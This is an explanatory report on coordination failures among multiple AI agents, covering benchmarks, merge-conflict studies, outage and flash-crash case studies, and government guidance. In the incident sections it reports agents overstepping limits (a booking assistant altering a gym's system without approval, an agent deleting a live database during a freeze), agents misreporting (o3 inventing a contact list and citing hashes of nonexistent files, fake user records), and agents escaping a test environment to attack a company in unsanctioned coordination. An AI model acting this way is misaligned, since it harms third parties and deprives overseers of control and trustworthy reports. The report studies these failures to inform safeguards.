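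The two sides also interpret the results of Silo-Bench differently. In this benchmark, each agent holds part of the information needed for an answer. Yang and colleagues trace 67.1% of the failures to agents that submitted answers too soon or held conflicting versions of the facts. Meiklejohn summarizes the results as showing that agents exchanged the right information and then failed to combine it. Making agents wait for one another would help if they had answered too soon, but not if they had all the information they needed and drew the wrong conclusion.

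Re-labelling the misalignment cases could settle part of this dispute. For each case, a labeller would need to establish three things:

- what the agent had read, and when;
- whether another agent changed it before the first one acted;
- whether the agent would have acted differently with the current value.

The last point requires running the agent several more times, because its answers vary. If most cases met all three conditions, locks and version checks could prevent up to a third of the failures in MAST. If few did, it would be more useful to write clearer task descriptions and improve checking.

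Re-labelling would not show how common stale reads are among agents that constantly edit the same files, because MAST contains few such teams. The mix of failures also depends on how a team is built. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the MAST teams shared a coordinator and a workspace. Three of the 14 kinds of failure, including repeated steps, depend on that arrangement and do not arise in the same form when each agent keeps a separate context.

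### Clashing code changes in public projects

Coding agents change some of the same code, and much of their work is public. On GitHub, a site where developers share code, agents submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge into the main version or reject. Researchers can replay these merges and count how often Git reports a conflict.

*AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) merged agents' proposals with the main version of each project. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) merged pairs of agents' proposals that had been open at the same time, taking one pair from each project in each category.

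| What the researchers merged | Number tested | Text conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's unmerged proposal and the main version | 107,026 | 27.7% |
| Two proposals from the same coding agent | 601 | 19.8% |
| Two proposals from different coding agents | 115 | 41.7% |

The 27.7% conflict rate is probably too high for agents' proposals in general. Git keeps no record of conflicts that people resolved before a merge, so Ogenrwot and Businge left out merged proposals. They began with 932,791 proposals and kept 142,652. If none of the merged proposals had conflicts, the overall rate would be about 4%. The conflicting change in the main version may also have come from a person, so the study doesn't isolate conflicts between agents.

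The study by Xu and colleagues found that between December 2024 and July 2025, 79.4% of agents' proposals were open at the same time as another agent proposal in the same project. Almost all of these overlaps were between two runs of the same product, such as OpenAI's Codex, and only 0.5% were between different products. Five open proposals form ten pairs, so if 20% of pairs conflict, there would be two conflicts on average.

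An open proposal may have been waiting weeks for a reviewer, with no agent still working on it. Ten projects account for 91.4% of the overlaps. The higher rate for different products is based on 115 pairs and may have little to do with the products themselves. Some developers may give the same job to two agents and keep the better result, which would produce clashing proposals by design.

About 42% of the reported conflicts involved more than overlapping edits to the same lines. In 26.8%, one proposal changed a file that the other deleted, and in 15.1%, both created the same file with different contents. Agents working from separate copies evidently make conflicting choices about what the project should contain as well as how to write it.

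Smaller changes conflicted less often in the data from Ogenrwot and Businge. The conflict rate was about 10% for proposals that changed around two lines and nearly 30% for those that changed around 25, and it levelled off at 32–33% for larger ones. The rate also varied by product, from about 15% for GitHub Copilot to about 32% for Codex, though people may use these products for different kinds of work. Agents could reduce conflicts by submitting smaller changes, but more proposals would then be open at once.

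It is unclear whether agents conflict more than people do. Ogenrwot and Businge cite an earlier study of 2,731 Java projects, in which nearly 20% of merges needed someone to step in. That study counted completed merges, while Ogenrwot and Businge counted unmerged proposals in many programming languages. They plan to compare agents' and people's proposals of similar size in the same projects, which would be a fair test.

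### What a text conflict misses

When Git detects a text conflict, it stops the merge and keeps both versions so that someone can choose between them. Resolving the conflict takes time, but no work is lost, unlike in a lost update. Conflicts also seem to be a minor reason why agent proposals are rejected. Ogenrwot and Businge cite research that traced just over 1% of rejected proposals to them.

Collisions are more dangerous when Git merges the changes without reporting a conflict. Xu and colleagues divide these collisions into two kinds. In a build conflict, the merged program doesn't compile. For example, one agent might change a function so that it needs an extra input, while another adds code that calls it without that input. In a semantic conflict, the program compiles but behaves wrongly because the two changes rely on incompatible assumptions.

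Neither repository study tested for semantic conflicts, so the share of pairs of agents' changes that clash in any way must be higher than the share with text conflicts, though by an unknown amount. Measuring the difference would require building every merged program and running its tests, and even then a semantic conflict would show up only if a test covered the behaviour that broke.

### Lost state inside the frameworks

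Some failures come from the software that connects the agents. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) examined 409 fixed bugs in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents. It included only defects in the frameworks' own code, so a more capable model would not remove them. Some bugs made the framework run steps in an unexpected order or ignore the user's settings. In one SmolAgents case, a manager agent returned an incomplete answer before collecting all the parallel results, an error an operator might easily blame on the model.

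Other bugs left gaps in the logs, a problem for every study that relies on them. The part of the frameworks that connects to the models had the most bugs, about a quarter of the total. But only 47% of the fixes there included a test to stop the bug from returning.

Khan documents two bugs that affect shared state directly. One is the lost update in ByteDance's deer-flow, which users had reported as an open issue. Khan modelled the fix and proved by computer that it takes the software from no protection to a level that rules out commits based on stale reads. The other is in the LangGraph component that runs an agent's tools, where actions could take effect out of the order the agent gave. A sequencer fixed this by making each action's effect final only after the effects of earlier actions.

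A framework's safeguards against conflicting changes don't protect data outside the framework. In *Are people hitting race conditions in multi-agent LangChain setups?*, a discussion on LangChain's forum, one participant explains that LangGraph agents return their changes to the framework, which combines parallel changes using a rule called a reducer, for instance by adding both items to a list. If agents edit a code folder or a company database directly, the reducer never handles those changes, so any protection has to come from the folder or database itself.

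The developer who started the discussion first noticed the problem when part of a feature was missing from a program that had built without errors. In a later test, five Claude Code agents worked on the same codebase at once, and about 24% of the intended changes disappeared, including all of one agent's login code. The program still built. The developer was working on a product to prevent such losses and gave few details of the test, so the 24% is weak evidence of how often this happens. The detection method, which compares what each agent reported finishing with what is still in the files, is useful anyway.

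Bug reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the number of reports depends on how many people use a framework and how carefully they look for bugs. Silent losses are among the bugs users are least likely to notice.

### How often agents meet

A company's risk depends first on whether its agents interact. In their mid-2026 consultation, Reid and colleagues had not yet seen a company deliberately connect agents across several business functions. Companies mainly provided staff with coding, research and personal assistants whose output a person or a program could check, and customers with tightly restricted agents that processed documents or answered questions.

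Some of the customer-facing systems had several agents, but often only one was active at a time. A router passed the whole original request to a specialist, which made misunderstandings unlikely and conflicting writes even less likely.

Reid and colleagues did not count how often different employees' assistants encounter each other by accident in shared documents, calendars and code. These encounters could become more common even if no company decides to connect its agents, because suppliers are building agents into everyday office software. Such assistants have no common coordinator, so any protection has to come from the document or calendar software.

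The consultation was small and informal. The report thanks ten people for it and describes its findings as a snapshot of a fast-moving field. The findings support the claim that deliberately connected agents were uncommon among the firms consulted, but not an estimate of the percentage of firms that used them.

Without such a percentage, the failure rates from experiments are easy to misread. Suppose a company runs 1,000 pairs of tasks a day, and 87% of the conflicting pairs go wrong, as in the tests by Lyu and colleagues. About 9 pairs will go wrong each day if 1% conflict, and 87 if 10% do. The company's losses then depend on how many of these failures it catches in time and whether it can undo the rest.

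The repository studies come closest to measuring how often tasks conflict, but they cover only code, where Git detects many of the conflicts. Calendars, customer records and server settings often lack an equivalent check, and the evidence on how often agents conflict there is mostly anecdotal.

Unnoticed failures make the true failure rate even harder to establish. On a benchmark, researchers know the right answer and can see when a run has failed. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) followed a single agent system in daily operation and recorded failures that stopped no task and triggered no alarm. People discovered them hours to months later.

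## Incident reports

When somebody notices a failure, the organisation responsible sometimes publishes the cause. One of the most precise accounts of a conflicting write concerns Amazon's data centres in Northern Virginia, where many services failed or slowed down for more than fourteen hours on 19 and 20 October 2025. The conflicting programs were ordinary automation, but they changed the same records at the same time and relied on checks they had made earlier, as AI agents do.

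### An old plan over a new one

The outage began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other Amazon services depend on. Other computers find it through DNS, which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two kinds of program kept DynamoDB's DNS entries current. The Planner regularly produced a plan of which machines should receive traffic, and the Enactor looked for the newest plan and applied it. Amazon ran three copies of the Enactor, each in a separate location, so that updates would continue if one failed.

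The failure took five steps:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, and began to work through a list of addresses. Unusual delays slowed it down.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor picked one up and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the newer plan with its old one. It did not repeat the check.
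4. The second Enactor ran its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the old plan that was now in force.
5. The main address lost all its entries. Because the plan in force no longer existed, no Enactor could apply a new one.

By the time the slow Enactor wrote, its check was out of date (a stale read), so it overwrote the newer plan (a lost update). Each write was a transaction, so two Enactors could not leave an address half changed, but the transaction did not include the check that justified the write. If the system had compared the two plans' ages again when it wrote, it would have rejected the old one. The clean-up had a similar gap, since it apparently chose plans by age without checking whether an address still used them.

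The overwrite alone would probably have done little harm, because the next plan would have replaced the old one. The deletion turned a temporary error into one the automation could not repair. Engineers identified the DNS fault after 50 minutes and restored the entries by 2:25 a.m., but by then the failure had spread.

EC2, which rents out virtual servers, keeps a lease on each of its physical machines and must use DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. Many leases lapsed during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, EC2 tried to renew so many at once that they expired again before it could finish, and the retries lengthened the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines, and all the leases were in place by 5:28 a.m.

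New servers could then start, but a backlog of network settings left some of them without a working connection. As a result, the health checks that remove broken machines from service alternated between failing and passing, and at times they removed healthy capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic removal, which brought the capacity back. This safety mechanism had made the cascade worse because it had no limit on how much it could remove at once. Amazon has since promised such a limit and a rule that slows incoming work when a queue grows long. It also disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the original fault.

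The diagnosis is about as reliable as a company's account of its own failure can be. It gives an exact sequence of events that explains both the empty record and the failed automatic repair, but it does not explain why the first Enactor was so slow.

That delay is the main reason the case carries over to AI agents. Amazon's programs normally finished quickly, so the gap between check and write was rarely long enough to matter, whereas a long gap is normal for AI agents. The recovery is harder to compare, because Amazon's engineers moved carefully when they had no procedure to follow, and AI agents may not. Hochstein (2026), a reliability engineer, predicts in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* that companies will let agents repair outages, and that one day the agents will make a complex outage worse before anybody calls a person. This is a forecast and not yet a documented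 case.

### The market crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets used automatic trading long before offices used AI agents, and the crash of 6 May 2010 tested both a circuit breaker and an undo rule. US share indices were already down more than 4% that afternoon. They then fell a further 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast, according to the official findings that TraderPlanet quotes. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the summary of the investigation by staff of the two market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC.

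A large investor wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In a calm market, this rule keeps a large order from overwhelming the buyers.

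But high volume doesn't always mean many buyers. Fast trading programs bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The selling program responded to this volume by selling faster. If such reselling raised volume from 20,000 to 60,000 contracts a minute, the program's sales would rise from 1,800 to 5,400 a minute, even though no new investor wanted to buy. As with the two booksellers, each program followed a sensible rule that used the other programs' behaviour as its input.

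At 2:45:28 p.m., just after the E-Mini contract reached its lowest price of the day, the futures exchange's circuit breaker stopped trading in it for five seconds. According to IFM (2011), the exchange's software had detected that the next trades would set off waiting sell orders and push the price beyond a permitted range. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared and the price began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Trading programs can place new orders within five seconds, though most people cannot make a decision that quickly.

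The timing is good evidence, though not proof, that the pause helped. The large seller's role is more debatable, and FOW's figures support both sides. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were not just trading for quick resale sold about 80,000 contracts and bought about 50,000. The program accounted for 35,000 of the sales. Without it, buying and selling would have roughly balanced. But the program kept running until 2:51. If it completed the order, it sold the remaining 40,000 contracts in about six minutes, more than twice as fast as before, while the price was rising. The order therefore can't explain the crash without the shortage of buyers.

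Part of the explanation emerged only in 2015, when US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and alleged that this had contributed to the imbalance. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud the next year. The 2010 findings had not mentioned him, even though the investigators had far better records than most companies keep of their agents.

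The five-second pause covered only the futures exchange. Many firms trading individual shares had their own automatic pauses, which stopped their programs when prices moved too sharply. Each pause protected the firm that used it, but together they removed buyers as prices fell. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges continued as normal. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports the regulators' early hypothesis that this mismatch made things worse. Benzinga's *SEC Report* notes that the market-wide circuit breakers were not triggered because the fall did not reach their lowest threshold.

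After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade priced at least 60% above or below the share's price at 2:40 p.m. This removed more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. Any cut-off would have treated some similar trades differently. If a share had cost $40 at 2:40, the exchanges cancelled a sale at $15 but let a sale at $17 stand.

Cancelling a trade can also disrupt a later trade that depended on it. If a trader buys a share at $15 and resells it at $20, and only the purchase is cancelled, the trader owes a share they don't have. A database would avoid this by also undoing the resale. The regulators' staff found that uncertainty over which trades would stand can make firms less willing to trade, so an undo rule works better if everyone knows its terms in advance.

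Later reforms rely more on prevention than on cancelling trades. Regulators introduced pauses for individual shares in 2010 and then replaced them with price bands, which block trades too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes. The market-wide breakers now halt trading when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, and they did so on four days in March 2020.

A trading halt gives buyers time to return but doesn't force them to. On 24 August 2015 the E-Mini fell 5%, its limit, before the stock market opened, and trading in it stopped for five minutes. According to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the main fund that tracks the E-Mini's index then opened 5.2% down.

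Exchanges can enforce these limits because every order passes through them. A company can do the same with its own agents only if all their actions go through software it controls.

### The list that four agents could not forget

Agents in the AI Village spent four days looking for an invented list of 93 contacts despite having plenty of human help, so the case is mainly about why a correction failed.

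AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, written by the team that runs the experiment, traces the list to OpenAI's model o3. The agents were organising a public reading of "Resonance", a story they had written. Claude Sonnet 3.7 misread o3's request to look up the list and created the empty file, naming it "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". The invented number now appeared in two places, but the second was copied from the first.

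The evidence for the list then appeared to grow. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline of the project, records that o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for files that weren't there. A hash is a code that a program calculates from a file's contents, so a missing file can't have one. Claude Opus 4 later tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox. The result contained the addresses of the agents and the project's help desk. Sonnet made a similar list and added three venues.

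A member of the human team told the agents that their lost sign-ups had never existed. One agent had probably made them up, he wrote, "and then you all recorded it to your memory". Each agent kept notes that it read at the start of later sessions. Correcting the claim in the group chat did not remove it from those notes, so the agents could read it again later. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the same problem in later work by the AI Village. After an agent has summarised its notes several times, only the conclusion remains, and the next agent cannot see what it was based on.

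Two simple limits might have helped. The shared record could have required a source for each claim, such as "o3 mentioned a list, but nobody has opened it", and a correction could have marked the claim as false in every agent's notes. A program could also have opened the file and counted its rows before any agent relied on it.

The sequence is well documented because the agents worked in public, but some details are uncertain. An AI model wrote the timeline, which carries a warning about possible errors, and its dates do not quite match the four days in the recap. The reason o3 invented the list is also uncertain, but AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* suggests that o3 often fills a gap with a placeholder and later reads it as fact. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may accept corrections more quickly.

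The agents did hold their event, and 23 people came. They had wasted time but had done nothing that anyone needed to undo.

### Locks, claims and roles in large coding teams

Companies that run many coding agents at once have published more about what they tried than most other users of agents. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, ran hundreds of agents on one project, a web browser built from scratch. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, and in a later, fuller account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes a series of arrangements:

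| Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|
| Equal agents that choose tasks from a shared file, protected by a lock | Twenty agents did the work of one to three |
| The same file with an optimistic check | Less waiting, but agents remained confused and avoided difficult tasks |
| A planner, a lead agent, workers and a judge | Most coordination problems disappeared, but the slowest worker held up the rest |
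| One lead agent that also plans | It had too many duties, stopped starting workers and declared the job finished too early |
| Planners that divide the job and pass tasks to workers with their own copies of the code | About 1,000 commits an hour at the peak |

A single lock can limit the output of a team. If each agent needs the lock for 20 minutes of every hour it works, three agents keep it in constant use, and any more agents can only wait. In general, if agents need the lock for a fraction *f* of their working time, the team can't do more work than 1/*f* agents could do without waiting. An output equal to that of two or three agents would mean each agent held the lock for a third to a half of its working time.

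Cursor's agents also forgot to release locks, tried to take locks they already held, and changed the file without a lock. More detailed instructions did not help, which supports having software manage locks so that agents cannot ignore them. The optimistic check removed much of the waiting, but no agent took responsibility for the hard parts of the browser until Cursor divided the roles.

In Cursor's final design, workers don't talk to one another. When a worker finishes its task, it sends a single report to the planner that assigned the task, including any concerns or unexpected findings. Cursor had also tried an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to queue for it.

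Cursor deliberately lets some errors through. When it required every commit to be free of errors, a single small mistake could halt the whole system, and many agents rushed to fix it and got in one another's way. Lin reports that the number of errors stayed small and steady after Cursor relaxed the rule, and suggests a final clean-up before release. This trade is reasonable for code that nobody uses yet, because developers can restore any earlier version, but it would be a poor one for agents that send payments.

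At Anthropic, a smaller team of agents had better results with locks. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents assigned to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. An agent locked a task by adding a small text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents tried to lock the same task, Git accepted the first lock and made the second agent choose another task. An agent could keep its lock indefinitely without delaying agents working on other tasks. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents usually resolved them.

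The claims worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to divide among the agents. They stopped helping when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. Because that was one huge task, every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents achieved no more than one would have.

Carlini solved this by changing the task. GCC, an established compiler, compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compiled the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault lay in the smaller group of files, which an agent could narrow down further. Different agents received different groups and so found different bugs. The lock had worked all along, but it was useful only when agents had separate tasks. Bugs that appeared only when two particular files were combined needed a separate search.

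Late in the project, the agents often broke old features while adding new ones, so Carlini introduced stricter automatic tests to block such changes. Cursor, by contrast, had loosened its checks. The two experiences may be compatible, since a test that protects existing features is less strict than a rule against all errors, and Cursor had many more agents waiting on each check.

Neither company ran a controlled comparison. Cursor changed its models and instructions along with the structure of its teams, so the new roles may not account for all of the improvement. Both companies sell the tools they describe and had little reason to exaggerate the failures, so their accounts of failure are probably more reliable than their accounts of success.

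Smaller accounts describe similar collisions. Welty, in *When your agents start breaking each other's code*, reports that two agents independently edited the same file during a day of heavy changes, causing database locks that crashed a live system. Davis, a writer at GitHub, mentions agents that close an issue another agent has just opened. She recommends giving agents a fixed list of permitted actions and a strict format for each. This prevents vague or malformed requests, but an agent with outdated information can still send a correctly formatted instruction to close the wrong issue. Her advice is general and includes no data from a particular case.

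People can cause the same failures as agents. In *The agents json wipe* (2026), a developer describes updating a project while a group of agents was working on it. Git found a conflict in the file where the agents kept their shared state. The developer resolved it by hand and overwrote the agents' work with an outdated version that looked right. Git protects against silent losses, but not when somebody resolves a conflict by picking the wrong version. Two days later, the developer adopted a rule that people must also work in a separate copy while the agents are running.

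### The gym class and other actions that agents could not undo

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported on an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user. The assistant changed the booking system without approval so it could reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. The Australian Signals Directorate published a notice about the case the next day (ASD, 2026).

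Only one agent took part, so the case isn't evidence about coordination, but it shows that an action can be easy to take and hard to reverse. Deleting a name from a waiting list may also delete the person's position, so the customer might have ended up at the back even if the assistant had been able to add them again. The gym's staff may have had records that the assistant lacked and could have used them to restore the customer's position, but only before the class took place.

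ASD attributes the behaviour to specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated goal through a loophole its user would not have wanted. That fits the reported facts, but they come from a news story, not a published technical investigation. Requiring the assistant to ask for approval before changing anything belonging to another customer would probably have prevented the harm. A better limit would have been for the gym's own software to stop one customer's account from altering another's booking, because that would have worked whatever assistant the customer used.

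Other single agents have destroyed far more. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when he realised that the agent was dismantling the live site, including a database with years of course records. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a programming platform, deleted a live database during a freeze on changes and created fake user records. The developers had to restore old backups by hand, according to The Stack's *You can restart an AI agent*.

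Restoring a backup is a crude remedy when several agents share a database. If the last backup dates from midnight and an agent deletes a table at noon, restoring it also erases twelve hours of correct work by everyone else. The Stack therefore calls for tools that can reverse one agent's actions alone. Such a reversal requires a log of who changed what, and it is safe only if nobody has since built on the changes.

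### Rates, near misses and untested remedies

These cases don't show how often such failures happen. Cursor's agents made about 10 million tool calls in a week, but Lin doesn't report how many harmful collisions occurred.

AWS commits to publishing a summary only when an event has a broad and significant effect on customers. Before October 2025, an Enactor might have applied an old plan many times, each time only briefly before the next plan replaced it. Customers would have noticed little, so AWS would not have published a summary. Such near misses would be the best warning of a serious failure, but they are the least likely to become public.

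Some publications describe an experiment based on an incident but not the incident itself. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents with contradictory instructions sabotaged one another's work on the same program. Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the test but does not describe that deployment.

Dramatic incidents get much more attention than small conflicts. When one office assistant deletes a calendar entry that another is using, the conflict will rarely get even a page. In July 2026, OpenAI agents left an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published 37 pages on the incident, and two outside research groups published another 91. According to Kovrr's *When 700 Agents Coordinate Without Being Told To* (2026), a post by a software vendor, about 1,200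 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, classes the incident as unsanctioned coordination. The agents were helping one another, so a lock or a fixed order of work would not have addressed the problem.

It is also hard to tell from a report whether a missing control would have worked. Amazon can test its remedy because its programs follow fixed rules. Engineers can slow down one Enactor, let another overtake it, and see whether the new check rejects the old plan. With AI agents, a useful test would repeat the incident many times from the same starting files and messages, with and without the control. Few companies save enough of those files and messages to do that.

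## What official guidance recommends, and on what grounds

Governments have had to advise companies on AI agents before anyone had run many tests of such agents, so their advice is based largely on expert judgement.

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote its May 2026 guidance with cyber security agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that aren't sensitive. Until security practices and standards mature, they want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Their readers include operators of critical infrastructure and defence systems, which helps explain the caution.

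The agencies support this advice with invented scenarios. One illustrates structural risks, which come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. A small flaw in the coordinating software makes several agents replan repeatedly and hand each other vague subtasks. The extra traffic strains the system, and parts of it fail. Some agents then make up results, which others accept as true. Finally, one agent picks a malicious tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the system and compromises a second agent. Experiments support some of these steps, such as agents accepting false claims from one another, but the agencies don't estimate how likely the whole chain is or how much their recommendations would reduce the risk.

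IMDA published Singapore's framework in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework relies heavily on case studies in which companies describe their own controls. These show that a control is practical, but rarely show what would have happened without it. A trial with Google provides more direct evidence. In that trial, an agent that helped people apply for social assistance often included personal details that the application didn't need, sometimes because it treated everything it was given as required.

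Reid and colleagues of the Gradient Institute wrote the Australian study of August 2026. The government paid for it but has not committed itself to any course of action. The study cites more research than the other two documents, including the work on failure logs and on models' shared mistakes. It offers a selection of controls for each failure and leaves the choice to the organisation. It sorts the controls into four kinds, which the shop with the mistaken €40 lamp can illustrate:

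| Kind of control | Purpose | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Stops a failure from starting | Software rejects price cuts above 10% |
| Recovery | Detects a failure and limits the harm | A circuit breaker pauses all mailings |
| Foundational | Supplies what other controls need | A log records who changed and read each price |
| Assurance | Tests whether the controls work | A tester plants a false price and sees who catches it |

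### Plenty on reversibility, little on ordering

IMDA lists reversibility among the factors that determine how much harm an error could do, along with the agent's access to sensitive data and whether it can change data or only read it. Autonomy and complexity affect how likely an error is, and IMDA counts a system of several interacting agents as more complex than one agent following a fixed sequence. It also warns that a change may be hard to reverse once it has created an obligation, such as a contract or a sale. An organisation therefore has to consider how others will respond to a change as well as whether the software can undo it.

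For systems with several agents, IMDA recommends structured messages instead of free text, limits on shared memory, and tests of the agents both individually and together. It also recommends a review before anyone alters an agent, because a small change to one can disrupt others. Wherever possible, software should enforce limits instead of relying on instructions in an agent's prompt. Cursor's experience supports this, since its agents ignored or forgot locks even when given detailed instructions.

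The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also recommend having a way to return a system to "known-good agent behaviours". Restoring an agent's behaviour does not necessarily undo its earlier actions. If a new version of a pricing agent has wrongly cut 600 prices, reinstalling the old version leaves the wrong prices in the database.

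These documents do not recommend locks or version checks for agents that write to the same record. The closest measures are IMDA's limit on shared memory and the Five Eyes agencies' advice to separate agents that read from agents that act. If only one agent may write to the guest list, no other agent can overwrite Maria's name, although that agent may still rely on an old copy. An organisation could follow most of the advice and still lose her name if it let two agents edit the list. The emphasis on security may explain the gap, because an update can be lost without an attacker or excessive permissions.

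### Permissions, identities and logs

The guidance is more useful on what an organisation needs before it can undo anything. Least privilege, which means giving each agent only the access its task requires, limits how much the agent can damage and how much someone may have to restore. Reid and colleagues add that authority should shrink with each delegation. If a marketing agent that is allowed to email all customers starts a helper for one region, the helper should be able to email only customers in that region.

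Each agent also needs its own identity. Suppose three agents use one account to update customer records, and one of them wrongly deletes 40. The log records 600 changes by that account that morning, but not which agent made each one. Separate identities would let an engineer find and reverse only the faulty agent's changes. Reid and colleagues recommend a distinct identity for every running copy of an agent, because two copies of the same model can do different things. They also recommend linking each identity to a named person responsible for the agent.

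Logs need protection from the agent's mistakes. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent with broad permissions that receives a request to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, destroying evidence that investigators might need. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

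The agencies also advise recording what information an agent retrieved. In a cascade, a record of changes shows where a false price came from, but only a record of reads shows which agents relied on it. The record of reads will have gaps, as the *S-Bus* experiments showed. The agencies acknowledge that detailed logs become very large and repetitive, so an organisation has to be able to search them quickly during an incident.

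Even a complete log may not show who or what caused a failure. Reid and colleagues distinguish three cases: records are missing, records are complete but the decisive step is hard to find, or no decisive step exists because many reasonable actions combined to cause the harm. The two booksellers are an example of the third. For such cases, Reid and colleagues suggest deciding in advance who is accountable for the system as a whole.

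### When the agents belong to different organisations

All of this assumes that one organisation controls the records and the agents. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into tiers by the rules that the interacting agents have in common:

| Tier | Example | Who can reverse an error |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent | A company's own coding and IT agents | The organisation, within its own systems |
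| Federated governance: several organisations accept common rules | Sellers' agents in an online marketplace | The parties or the marketplace, under terms agreed beforehand |
| Open environment: no common authority | An assistant dealing with an unknown company's agent | Nobody, unless the other side cooperates or the law compels it |

A company can move down this table without noticing. If it builds a customer-service agent for people and a customer connects their own AI assistant, the company's agent now deals with an agent the company doesn't govern.

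Reid and colleagues give an example of a purchase that crosses a boundary. A company authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it relies on the old limit and agrees to a price above the new one. A second check just before the agreement would have prevented the error. Once the agent has agreed, the company can't cancel the purchase on its own.

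Because the agents work for different companies, each company has a log of only its own side of the exchange, and the two logs may not fit together. If both agents worked for the same company, an engineer could look up the whole exchange in one log. The companies may also use the same word differently. One may take "deadline" to mean the day the servers leave the warehouse, and the other may take it to mean the day they arrive. Reid and colleagues cite a warning from OWASP, which publishes lists of software security risks, that attackers could exploit such differences.

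The two companies also have no shared transaction. Within a single database, a transaction can ensure that a payment is recorded only if the sale is too. To get the same guarantee between companies, their systems would have to commit together, and the seller would have to keep stock locked while the buyer's agent decided. Most sellers have little reason to accept that.

Neither company is entitled to reverse the other's actions. The seller may already have shipped the servers or hired a subcontractor. The buyer has to ask for a cancellation or use the marketplace's dispute process, which takes far longer than the agents took to agree.

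Common rules can replace some of what is missing. Reid and colleagues compare this with a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries follow the same international framework. For agents, they propose a shared log in which each company signs the record of its own agents' actions. A signature shows that the company stands by the entry, but not that the action happened. They also propose that both agents restate the terms in a fixed format before they commit, and then have a cooling-off period. With a day's delay, the manager could have spotted the server purchase and cancelled it, but the seller would have had to hold the servers for that day without knowing whether the sale was final.

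A cooling-off period doesn't help with leaked data, because the recipient can copy it at once. The drug company MSD avoids some of this risk by limiting where agents can act. According to IMDA, an agent built into software that MSD buys from an outside supplier can by default act only within that supplier's platform.

In open environments, no organisation issues identities that all agents recognise. Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a free service that solved a similar problem for websites by issuing certificates automatically, but nobody has set up an equivalent for agents. A circuit breaker would have to stop activity on many platforms at once to avoid a mismatch like the one between exchanges in the 2010 crash. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted everyone else's business. Reid and colleagues therefore advise organisations to treat unknown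 agents as potentially hostile. The safest option is for organisations to give their own agents a narrow task and few possible actions.

### Human approval of irreversible steps

All three documents recommend human approval for the most consequential actions. IMDA says approval may be needed for irreversible actions, such as permanent deletions, payments and messages, and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. The case for approval is strongest when an earlier agent has finished its work but got it wrong, as with the €40 price. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners insist that system designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that misjudges an action may also misjudge whether to ask.

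Agents can produce requests faster than people can consider them. If a group of agents takes 1,000 actions an hour and a careful review takes 30 seconds, reviewing every action would occupy more than eight people full time. If only 5% of the actions need approval, one person can review them in 25 minutes of each hour.

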